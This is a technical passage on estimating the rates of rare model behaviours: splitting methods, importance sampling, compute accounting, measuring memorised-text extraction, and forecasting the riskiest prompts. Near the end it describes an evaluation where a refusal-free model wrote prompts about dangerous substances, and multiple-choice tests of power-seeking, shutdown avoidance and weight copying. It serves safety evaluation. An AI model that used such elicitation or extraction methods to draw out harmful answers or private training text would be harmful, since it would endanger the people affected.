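Splitting keeps the original model and puts more effort into promising texts. Suppose a one-in-a-million event has six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. Estimating one stage from N texts gives a relative variance of 9 ÷ N. In the ideal case, the stages are independent and their relative variances add up to 54 ÷ N. A relative standard error of 10% then requires 5,400 texts per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for counting.

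The stages can be levels of a score, such as a judge's rating of how harmful a text is. Adaptive multilevel splitting starts with a population of samples and sets a threshold that a fixed share of them pass. It discards the rest, copies the samples that passed, and randomly changes the copies to find new samples above the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed at each level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle in RARETRAP, a method for models whose internals are inaccessible.

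The stages can also be positions in the text. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel and pauses every few tokens to copy promising prefixes and drop others. It weights the prefixes to keep the estimate correct. If it replaces one prefix with five copies, for example, each copy gets a fifth of the original's weight.

Splitting can only copy prefixes that the model has already produced. Of 1,000 texts from the two-branch model, about 100 take branch B. Continuing 500 texts from each branch, with adjusted weights, reduces the variance to about 41% of the variance from counting. Over 40% of the remaining variance comes from chance variation in how many of the original 1,000 texts took branch B, which copying cannot reduce. Splitting works best when a text approaches the event gradually and its progress is visible.

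### Choosing which prefixes to copy

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a splitting method from molecular simulation. At each checkpoint, the software sorts the unfinished texts into groups and gives every group about the same number of copies. Each group keeps its total weight, so a group with 1% of the weight can receive as much computing as one with 90%. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but good groups contain texts with similar chances of leading to a hit. The researchers group texts by the network's internal activations early on, when a judge has little text to assess, and later by the judge's score.

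Another approach is to learn which prefixes are promising. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a "twist function" to do this. It works much like a potential, but it guides the sampling itself, so that prefixes are sampled about as often as hits begin with them. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, four of the researchers who developed weighted ensemble sampling, combined twisting with adaptively chosen levels. In a later paper, they group this method with those that learn a proposal.

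Learning requires examples, which are scarce when the event is rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) point out in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that twist functions become hard to learn when the wanted outputs are unlikely under the original model. Angell and colleagues' method for choosing the settings has a similar problem because it also needs hits, whereas weighted ensemble sampling needs no training.

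Liu and colleagues compared the three approaches by estimating how often TinyStories-33M, a small model, continues a children's story with toxic text. Their reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ comes from only 13 hits in about a million ordinary texts, so it has a relative standard error of about 28%. This is too large to rank the methods by how close their average estimates come to the reference. The spread of the estimates over repeated runs of 14,336 texts is more informative.

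| Method | Standard deviation of one run's estimate | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Counting (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| Steered proposal | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% |

The best weighted ensemble needed about half as many texts as counting for the same variance. The other two methods produced hits in most runs, but their estimates varied more than counting's would have. These standard deviations are rough because there were 40 runs and a few estimates were very large. The choice of groups mattered a lot. With random groups, 91% of the weighted ensemble's runs produced no hits.

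### Samplers for scores and for single tokens

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often stories reach extreme values of a score, such as the readability index. To make extreme scores more common, they multiply each text's probability by an exponential function of its score. The resulting distribution can't be sampled token by token, so they repeatedly cut a story, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to a rule that produces the right proportions in the long run. They do this for exponential functions of different strengths and combine all the samples using estimated weights.

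With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the method reached readability scores far beyond those that direct sampling found. Its confidence intervals for extreme scores were also much narrower. But doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates for the most extreme scores by nearly their full size. The researchers conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Direct sampling produced too few stories with these scores to check the estimates independently.

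In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models with random inputs. They vary the network's final activations instead of the input text, and set the levels by how close the target token comes to being the top choice. For all three model sizes, their estimates had smaller errors on a logarithmic scale than those of the best earlier method. But their method samples activations from a fitted distribution, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes.

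### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, can start without any hits. It trains the copy to raise a substitute signal that increases as the event becomes more likely, such as the average log-probability of the target token. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token distributions close to the original's, and the software strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

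The main tests estimated the chance that a particular token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens from GPT-2 or Gemma 2. Yang and colleagues could calculate accurate reference values for these events with the stopped sum. For the rarest events, with probabilities around 10⁻⁹, the reference values have relative standard errors of about 1%. The stopped sum makes importance sampling unnecessary for these events, but they let researchers test importance sampling at rates too low to estimate by counting.

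A method passed the accuracy test if 95% of its estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate. Counting passes once 95% of runs contain a hit, which takes about 3 ÷ P texts for an event with probability P. For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, counting needed about 92 million texts, while the trained proposal needed about 1,100, plus 38,400 for training. With training included, the trained proposal was about 950 times as efficient as counting.

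Events with several parts were harder. When three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the best result was a 35-fold saving in compute, including training. When they could appear in any order, the best saving was 11-fold, on a somewhat more common event. Allowing any order creates more ways for the event to occur, and the proposal has to cover them all. For the most common ordered event, which had a probability of 0.26%, training brought the method's compute to about 60 times that of counting.

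Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on single-token events. They gave it 1.38 times as much compute as their own method, and it was accurate for moderately rare events but found no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

The 2026 methods differ as much in how well their developers could check them as in how they work:

| Study | How it reaches rare events | Reference | Rarest events with a reference |
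|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Steers activations | 10,000 texts per request | 10⁻⁴, with one hit |
| Dorman and colleagues | Favours extreme scores | About 4 million texts | Few or no hits at the extremes |
| Liu and colleagues | Copies promising prefixes | About 1 million texts | About 10⁻⁵, with 13 hits |
| Parulekar and Liu | Raises levels in activation space | 4.3 billion inputs | 10⁻⁹, with about four hits |
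| Yang and colleagues | Trains a copy of the model | Stopped sums | 10⁻⁹, with an error of about 1% |

### Low estimates that look precise

A proposal that undersamples one route to the event usually gives an estimate that is too low, and the sample may show no sign of the problem. Suppose someone designs a proposal for the two-branch model knowing only about the hits through branch A. It takes branch A 99.9% of the time and then produces the target with probability 0.5. It takes branch B 0.1% of the time and leaves the target's probability there at 0.2. This proposal still satisfies the support condition, so the estimator is unbiased.

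In nine out of ten runs of 500 texts, no hit goes through branch B. About half of the texts are hits, all with the same weight, so the apparent relative standard error is only 4.5%. But the estimate is about 0.0009, less than a twentieth of the true rate of 0.0209. In the tenth run, a hit through branch B has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate to about 0.2, ten times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but almost every one is badly wrong, and repeating the run a few times would probably produce the same low figure. Sampling 500 texts from the original model and counting would have found about ten hits.

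Tests on real models show the same pattern. For one request in the hate and harassment category, Liu and colleagues found that 3.79% of 10,000 texts from Llama 3.1 8B contained harmful answers. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an average estimate of 0.79% over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.42 percentage points. The steered proposal gave 2.13%, and the weighted ensemble gave 3.19%.

If the definition of a hit changes, texts that the altered model rarely produces can start to count as hits. In another test, Liu and colleagues set up each method for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same texts with a lower threshold. The reference rate rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The steered and twisted methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories, so their estimates were about 60% too low. The best versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within 3% of the reference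 rate because their texts still came from the original model.

Mixing in some of the original model helps, but how much depends on the method. Angell and colleagues mix the two models' distributions at every token, which satisfies the support condition but lets the ratios multiply. If the original model makes up half the mixture at each token, a weight can still reach 2²⁰, or about a million, after 20 tokens. It is safer to draw 10% of complete texts from the original model and the rest from the altered one. The evaluator then divides each text's original probability by its probability under the whole mixture, so no weight can exceed 10. The variance is at most about ten times that of counting, however bad the altered model is.

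### What the effective sample size misses

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which for weighted samples is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is 500 if 500 weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others together. A low value is a reliable warning. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, which uses sequential Monte Carlo to solve mathematics problems, reports that a low effective sample size strongly predicts failure.

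A high effective sample size is much less informative, because the formula includes only texts that the proposal has produced. In nine out of ten runs of the two-branch example, all hits have the same weight, so their effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues make the general point that undiscovered routes can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high. In Liu and colleagues' story test, the version with random groups had the highest effective sample size, even though it found no hits in 91% of its runs.

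Another check is that the weights of all sampled texts, including non-hits, should average 1. In the two-branch example, a run with no texts through branch B has an average weight of about 0.9, which shows that a tenth of the original model's probability is missing. But if the neglected route has a probability of only 10⁻⁵, the average falls short by the same amount, which is too little to notice.

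### Checking a proposal with ordinary hits

A better test uses hits from the original model, because they follow each route as often as the model does. The evaluator computes the importance weight each one would have under the proposal. If w is the average of these weights, the proposal's relative variance per text is w ÷ P − 1, so even a rough estimate of w is enough to judge the proposal. In the two-branch example, the hits that the proposal usually finds have a weight of 0.0018, but 96% of the original model's hits go through branch B and have a weight of 100, so a single hit from the original model would probably reveal the problem.

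This test needs at least a few ordinary hits, so it works only for rates high enough to measure by counting. For rarer events, an evaluator can test the same procedure on a broader definition of the event or on prompts where hits are more common. Success there is encouraging, but the rarest hits may follow different routes. An ordinary sample of 10,000 texts without hits would still refute an importance-sampling estimate of 1%, but it cannot show that an estimate of 10⁻⁹ misses a route with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Agreement between two proposals is also inconclusive if their designers worked from the same known examples, since both may miss the same routes.

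## How much computing each method needs for the same precision

Most comparisons so far have been based on the number of texts each method needs, but some methods take more computing per text. Looking ahead for a phrase adds token evaluations at every position, and importance sampling needs probabilities from two models. If a method needs half as many texts but twice as much computing for each one, the total computing is the same.

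### Variance multiplied by cost

Averaging over n independent texts divides the variance per text by n. To bring the variance of the average down to a chosen level v, an evaluator needs (variance per text) ÷ v texts, so the total cost is

variance per text × average cost per text ÷ v

The level v is the same for every method, so the unbiased method with the smallest product of variance and computation needs the least computation to reach it. *On the effective dimension and multilevel Monte Carlo* (2021) calls this product the work-normalized variance and describes it as a standard measure, citing a 1992 paper by Glynn and Whitt.

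Suppose counting has a variance of 0.02 per text and takes 100 token evaluations per text, while another method has a variance of 0.005 and takes 300. Multiplying variance by evaluations per text gives 2 for counting and 1.5 for the other method. For the same precision, the second method needs a quarter as many texts but three quarters as much computing.

### What one text costs

The next table gives rough costs for a text of T tokens, leaving out the prompt.

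| Method | Token evaluations per text | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | T | Judging each text |
| Stopped sum for one token | T | Almost none |
| Avoidance product for one token | T, with no early stop at the target | New texts for every target |
| Looking ahead for a phrase of L tokens | (L + 1) × T | New evaluations for every phrase |
| Importance sampling with a separate altered model | About 2T | Judging each text, and building the proposal once |

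Importance sampling takes about twice as much computing per text because the altered model generates the text and the original model then scores it. The extra computing is smaller if the altered model generates only the first ten tokens, because only those need probabilities from both models. The avoidance product doesn't need this extra computing, because removing one token from the original distribution gives the altered one.

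Judging can take more computing than everything else. The arithmetic needed to evaluate one token grows roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters generates 300-token answers, and a judge with 70 billion parameters processes 500 tokens of instructions and answer. Judging one answer then takes as much computing as about 4,400 token evaluations on the smaller model, nearly 15 times as much as generating it. Scoring the answer a second time for importance sampling would add only about 6% to the total. When judging takes this much computing, the total depends far more on the number of texts judged than on the computing needed to generate them.

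Extra calculations can be worthwhile when the samples are slow or difficult to generate. *Product-form estimators* (2021) studies a method that does many more calculations on the same samples, which makes sense if they come from long simulations or real experiments. Similarly, in the readability estimates by Re and colleagues, once the stories and their next-token distributions existed, the potentials needed only ordinary processors, so even a 12% reduction in variance took little extra computing.

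The evaluator builds a proposal only once, so the computing this takes matters less when the estimate must be more precise. If building it takes as much computing as generating 50,000 ordinary texts, and the finished proposal reaches a relative standard error of 10% with 1,000 texts that each take twice the usual computing, the total is equivalent to 52,000 ordinary texts. Counting then takes less computing for any event with a rate above about 0.2%. For a relative standard error of 1%, both methods need 100 times as many texts, but building the proposal takes no more computing than before. The total is then equivalent to 250,000 ordinary texts, and counting takes less computing only for rates above about 4%. Using one proposal for many prompts also spreads the computing needed to build it over more texts.

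### Scoring a given text is faster than generating one

The number of token evaluations measures how much arithmetic a method needs, but not how long it takes. With a 50-token prompt, generating 50 more tokens takes 99 token evaluations and scoring a given 50-token continuation takes 100, yet scoring is much faster. During generation, the network can't process a token until the software has drawn it, so the network runs 49 more times after processing the prompt. Each of these runs has its own overhead and must read the model's weights from memory to process a single token. During scoring, the text already exists, so the network can process all 100 tokens in one run.

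Generating many texts in parallel narrows the time gap between generation and scoring somewhat, because each run of the model then adds one token to every text. According to Cooper and colleagues, scoring has the greatest time advantage for small models, where the overhead of each step is a larger share of the total time. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the ratio of measured times is closer to the ratio of token evaluations.

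Caching prevents the network from repeating work. For each token it has processed, the software stores the intermediate results that later tokens will need, so extending a text by one token takes one token evaluation instead of a fresh pass over the whole prefix. Texts that continue the same prompt can also share its cache. With a prompt of a tokens and M texts of T tokens each, the total is

a + (T − 1) × M

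token evaluations, compared with (a + T − 1) × M if the software processes the prompt again for every text. Sharing the cache nearly halves the work for a 50-token prompt and 50-token answers. For a 2,000-token prompt with answers of the same length, it cuts the work about 42-fold. The saving isn't automatic, since standard generation software often reprocesses the prompt for each batch of texts.

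Even with a cache, later tokens take slightly more computing because the network has to use information from every earlier token. Based on Cooper and colleagues' calculation for Llama 2 7B, this extra work adds only about 0.4% at a length of 100 tokens but would double the computing per token at about 25,000. The number of token evaluations is therefore a less reliable measure of computing for AI agents that produce very long transcripts.

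### Many targets from one sample

A next-token distribution contains the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so the evaluator can compute stopped sums for every token from one set of texts. Generating 4,000 GPT-2 texts of 100 tokens takes about 400,000 token evaluations, whether the evaluator wants estimates for one token or all 50,257. Storing all the distributions would take about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per probability, but the software can keep a running total for each token instead.

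The avoidance product has to forbid its target during generation, so each target needs its own texts. For a few targets, the extra computing may be worthwhile because the method's variance is guaranteed never to be higher than that of counting. For thousands of targets, the stopped sum needs far less computing because it can use the same texts for all of them. However, estimates from the same texts have related errors. If the sample happens to contain too few medical texts, the estimates for "patient", "dose" and "clinic" will probably all be too low.

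Averaging the model's probabilities for a phrase requires extra look-ahead evaluations. For a five-token phrase, each text takes six times as much computing as with counting, so 600,000 token evaluations cover 6,000 texts of 100 tokens with counting but only 1,000 with look-ahead. With the same amount of computing, averaging is more precise only if look-ahead reduces the variance per text more than sixfold. For the same precision, averaging needs 60% as much computing as counting if the variance falls tenfold, and 150% as much if it falls fourfold.

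The same calculation applies outside language models. *A framework for adaptive Monte-Carlo procedures* (2010) describes methods that evaluate a function twice per sample, so they are worthwhile only if they at least halve the variance. For rare phrases, averaging probabilities usually reduces the variance by a far larger factor than it increases the computing per sample. In Re and colleagues' main experiment, it needed a median of 1.24% of the computing that counting needed. The multiplier of six probably overstates the extra time, because the phrase is known in advance and the network can score its tokens in parallel from the cached prefix.

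### Exact copies of memorised text

Memorised text shows how much the choice of method can matter, because one small change in the question makes the cheapest method impractical. Developers often test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage, always choosing the most probable next token, and checking whether the result matches the original. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace this yes-or-no test with the exact probability P that the model reproduces the passage. They then calculate how many attempts, n, give a chance c of at least one copy:

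n = log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − P)

In one example, always choosing the most probable token reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable. After that token, every remaining correct token was the most probable. With top-k sampling, the passage had a probability of 16.2%, so getting a copy would take about six attempts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one copy would take 17.

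As a check, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, an open model. The observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't have to write from left to right. For these models, P is the product of the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

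Hayes and colleagues' main experiments used 10,000 emails from Enron. Scoring each email takes 100 token evaluations, or about a million for all of them. The researchers examined up to 500,000 attempts per email, which would have taken about 245 billion token evaluations by sampling. The exact probabilities also changed the results. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the emails on the usual test, but 9.04% could be extracted with enough attempts. Pythia 1B seemed to have memorised more than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the usual test, but with repeated sampling GPT-Neo reproduced more emails at every number of attempts.

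Exact scoring can also measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked how probable a passage must be before its probability is evidence of memorisation. They compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors, and used the highest probability in each newer book as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of generating the passage at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ samples, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples per second.

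### Searching for near-copies

A copy with one comma missing is still a copy for most purposes, including copyright and privacy. There are far too many possible near-copies to compute the model's probability for each one, but counting still works because a program can easily check whether a generated text is close enough to the original. If the model produces near-copies of a passage at a rate of 0.001, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 generated texts.

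In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues use a version of beam search instead. They give the model 50 tokens of a passage and look for 50-token continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The model uses top-k sampling with k = 40. The search goes as follows:

1. The network processes the prompt, and the software keeps the 20 most probable first tokens.
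2. The software extends each of the 20 partial texts with its 40 permitted next tokens. This gives 800 candidates, each with an exact probability from the chain rule.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates, discards the rest and repeats the previous step.
4. At the last token, it keeps all 800 candidates and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original.

The search takes 50 token evaluations for the prompt and 20 for each of the next 49 steps, the same number as generating 20 ordinary texts.

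| Method | Token evaluations per passage |
|---|---|
| Scoring the exact copy | 100 |
| Beam search for near-copies | 1,030 |
| Counting with 3,000 texts, for a 95% chance of at least one hit at a rate of 0.001 | 147,050 |
| Counting with 100,000 texts, for a 10% relative standard error at that rate | 4,900,050 |

If a model produced near-copies at a rate of 0.001, counting would have only a 2% chance of finding one in 20 texts. At a rate of 0.01, the chance would be 18%.

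In a test of Llama 2 7B on one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the search found near-copies with a total probability of about 0.01, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from three counting runs of 10,000 texts each. The counting estimate has a relative standard error of nearly 6%, so the search could have found anything from about 80% of the true total to nearly all of it. The model produces near-copies of this passage at a fairly high rate, and the search may do worse on other passages.

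However, the search should do well on memorised text. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 0.87. At most nine tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, so at least 41 must be the model's first choice. Such a text usually stays among the 20 most probable candidates throughout the search. It is certain to stay there if the probability of the text so far always stays above 1/21, or about 4.8%. To displace it, 20 other candidates would have to be at least as probable, and the probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

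One version of the search can also stop early, because it discards a partial text as soon as no continuation could bring it within five edits of the original. If no partial texts are left after three steps, the search has used at most 110 token evaluations. Counting can't stop early like this, and most passages in a large survey aren't memorised, so the average saving could be greater than the table shows. But the search works step by step and has to store and reorder 20 caches per passage, so it doesn't get the speed of parallel scoring.

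Near-copies mattered a great deal. For the *Gatsby* passage with an exact-copy probability of 0.1431 under Llama 1 13B, the search found a total of at least 0.716, five times as much. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the novel reached the threshold of 0.001 only when near-copies were counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact copy had a probability of zero because top-k sampling excluded at least one of its tokens. Often the near-copy differed only trivially from the original. One version with different spacing around a dash had a probability of 0.777.

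### What a lower bound can settle

The variance-times-compute rule doesn't apply to beam search, because beam search gives a lower bound rather than an unbiased estimate. It has no variance, so it would be infinitely efficient by that rule, but its result is too low whenever the search has discarded a qualifying text. Repeating the search doesn't reveal this error, and averaging over many passages doesn't cancel it. Keeping more partial texts usually reduces the error, but not at a known rate like the one for counting.

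A lower bound is enough to prove that a rate exceeds some threshold. If a search finds near-copies with a total probability of 0.01, the model will produce a near-copy at least once in 100 attempts on average, even if the search missed others. Cooper and colleagues use the bound this way to show that OLMo 2 32B reproduces at least 2.57% of a sample of Wikipedia passages with a probability of at least 0.001 when near-copies are included, compared with 1.42% for exact copies only.

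The lower bound can't show that a model is safe, because a result of zero might mean either that near-copies are extremely unlikely or that the search discarded them all. One version of the search also adds up the probability of the discarded partial texts that could still have led to near-copies. This gives a guaranteed upper bound, but it is often too high to be useful. Comparing two models by their lower bounds is also risky, because the search may find 90% of the total probability of near-copies for one model and 30% for the other.

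The error can be large, as results for *The Da Vinci Code* show. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports how much of the book Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a 95% chance, given a set number of attempts per passage. With 100,000 attempts, exact copies cover 12.3% of the book and near-copies 18.7%. With 3 × 10²¹ attempts, exact copies cover 68.5% and near-copies only 51.5%. The true figure for near-copies can't be lower than the one for exact copies, because every exact copy also counts as a near-copy. At very low probabilities, the search misses even the original passage, which a single scoring pass would have found. Adding the exact copy's probability whenever the search misses it would fix this error with little extra computation, but other near-copies would still be missing.

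### When the probability is spread over many texts

Beam search works for memorised passages because a few texts have most of the probability. But suppose a target event has a rate of 0.01, spread evenly over a million texts with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each. Even if all 800 texts from the search qualified, they would add up to 0.000008, less than a thousandth of the true rate. The precision of counting doesn't depend on how the probability is spread, and about 10,000 sampled texts would give a relative standard error of 10%. Harmful answers are more like this example than like memorised passages, because a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways. Boyd and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary prose when they tested beam search on Wikipedia text.

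Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, remove the bias by choosing at random which partial texts to keep. The chance of keeping a partial text is proportional to its probability, up to a maximum of 1, and the software divides the probability of each text it keeps by that chance. Suppose four partial texts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and there is room for two. The first is always kept. The others have chances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of taking the second place, and the one chosen counts as 0.5 (0.2 ÷ 0.4 or 0.1 ÷ 0.2). On average, each partial text counts for its original probability, so the final sum is unbiased. Always keeping the two most probable would lose 0.3 of the total probability.

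One test used a model of DNA to compute the probability of a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Several DNA sequences can encode the same amino acid. With three possibilities for each, a chain of 13 amino acids would have about 1.6 million possible DNA sequences, and no small group would account for most of the probability. A search that kept the most probable sequences took more than five minutes to reach the 13th amino acid. The randomised version reached the 200th in about five seconds, but that is the time for a single run, and the precision depends on how much the results vary between runs.

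The difference between the average randomised estimate and the ordinary search's result also shows how much probability the search missed. In a published study of reading times, removing the bias changed the total estimated surprisal (the negative log-probability of the words) by 106 natural-log units but did not change the study's conclusions.

The randomised method requires a way to tell whether a partial text can still lead to the target. This is possible for near-copies, because the software can calculate the fewest edits any continuation would need. Random selection could therefore turn the search for near-copies into an unbiased estimator, but its results would then vary from run to run and its total could be too high.

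## Estimating a rate across many prompts

A widely used model receives millions of different prompts, so its overall rate of harmful answers is an average over prompts. The exact rate for one prompt reveals little about the rates for others. The choice between counting and averaging probabilities therefore matters less than for a single prompt, and the number of prompts tested matters more.

### Variation between prompts and noise within them

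Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the target event. The quantity to estimate is the average of p over all the prompts people might send. To estimate it, an evaluator draws N prompts at random, generates M texts for each, computes the fraction of each prompt's texts in which the target event occurs, and averages the N fractions.

A prompt's share of hits varies for two reasons. Some prompts have a higher p than others, and for a given prompt the share varies around p with variance p(1 − p) ÷ M. By the law of total variance, the two variances add up. Averaging over N independent prompts divides the sum by N:

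variance of the estimate = (variance of p) ÷ N + (average of p(1 − p)) ÷ (N × M)

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same formula for scores that are not limited to 0 and 1. The variance of p is the between-prompt variance, and the average of p(1 − p) is the within-prompt variance. Averaging the model's probabilities reduces only the within-prompt variance, because it gives a more precise estimate of p for the prompts in the sample but no information about other prompts.

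Suppose 1% of prompts produce the target 20% of the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is 0.002. The between-prompt variance is 0.01 × 0.2² − 0.002² = 0.000396, and the within-prompt variance is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0016. With one text per prompt, the total variance is 0.001996. Computing every prompt's p exactly would leave 0.000396, about a fifth of the total. After that, only sampling more prompts can reduce the estimate's variance. A sample of 1,000 prompts contains 10 that can produce the target on average, but it could easily contain 7 or 13, and the estimate rises and falls with that number.

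If p were 0.002 for every prompt, the overall rate would be the same, but there would be no between-prompt variance, so computing p exactly for one prompt would give that rate.

### Dividing a budget

The next table shows what a relative standard error of 10% requires in the example with 1% risky prompts.

| Texts per prompt | Prompts needed | Texts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,900 | 49,900 |
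| 5 | 17,900 | 89,500 |
| 20 | 11,900 | 238,000 |
| 100 | 10,300 | 1,030,000 |
| Exact p for each prompt | 9,900 | None |

For a fixed total number of texts, one text per prompt is always at least as good as several. Multiplying the variance by the total, N × M, gives M × (between-prompt variance) + (within-prompt variance), which is smallest when M is 1. Several texts per prompt make sense only when prompts are scarce or take a lot of computing. If each new prompt costs c times as much as one more text, the best number of texts per prompt is

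M = √(c × within-prompt variance ÷ between-prompt variance)

Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes as many token evaluations as generating 20 answers of 100 tokens, so c is 20 if the software processes each prompt only once. With that c, the best M in the example is about nine. Generating nine texts per prompt takes about 40% as much computing as generating one per prompt for the same precision.

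If the evaluator instead cares only about a fixed set of prompts, such as a list of known attacks, the between-prompt variance drops out, and the evaluator should sample more texts for the prompts whose results vary most. Neyman allocation makes each prompt's number of texts proportional to the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) when each result is a hit or a miss. Since p is unknown, *Position* (2025) proposes running a small trial on every prompt, then dividing the remaining budget according to the estimated standard deviations.

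With 1,000 prompts, ten of them risky, and 10,000 texts, dividing the texts equally gives a relative standard error of 20%. Sampling all the texts from the ten risky prompts would give 2%. But a trial of five texts has a 33% chance of finding no hits for a risky prompt. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the prompt gets no more texts and its estimated rate stays at zero. If the other risky prompts get many more texts, the overall estimate is about a third too low on average. The evaluator can remove this bias by giving every prompt at least one further text and leaving the trial texts out of the final average.

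### Error bars and comparisons between models

Treating all N × M texts as independent makes an estimate look too precise. In the example with 1,000 prompts and 100 texts each, the true relative standard error is 32%, but this treatment gives 7%. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the N prompt averages, which includes both kinds of variance. A further correction is needed when prompts are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

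Estimating the between-prompt variance is harder because, as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out, the spread of the estimated rates includes sampling noise. With ten texts per prompt, the estimated rates in the example have a variance of 0.000556, 40% higher than that of the true rates. Subtracting the average of (estimated rate) × (1 − estimated rate) ÷ (M − 1) corrects for this but requires at least two texts per prompt.

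When two models answer the same prompts, much of the between-prompt variance cancels in the difference between their scores, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variance for many pairs of models and found that within-prompt variance was usually the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the typical standard error of the difference was 6 percentage points. Using the same questions for both models, or averaging over several answers, reduced it to 4 points, and doing both reduced it to 1 or 2. Averaging probabilities can therefore be more useful for ranking two models than for estimating either model's rate.

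### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small sample

Sometimes the risky prompts are so rare that no sample of practical size contains one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompts, but ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment have the same difficulty with rare events.

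Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such prompts by extrapolation. Even if no answer in the test is harmful, some prompts come closer to producing one than others, and their elicitation probabilities show how close. The researchers forecast three quantities for a deployment with n prompts:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts
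- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one hit if the model answers each prompt once

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a high score is often close to a linear function of that score. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

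For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 1.7%.

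### How Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities

The misuse tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers measured the answers in three ways. They computed the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, and the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the prompt and the words before it. Each of these takes a single pass through the model. They also sampled complete answers and counted those that contained the key word anywhere, which takes much more computing.

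The other tests were about misaligned actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular use, such as giving legal advice. They combined these with 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability of the misaligned choice, which the researchers could read directly from the model's next-token distribution.

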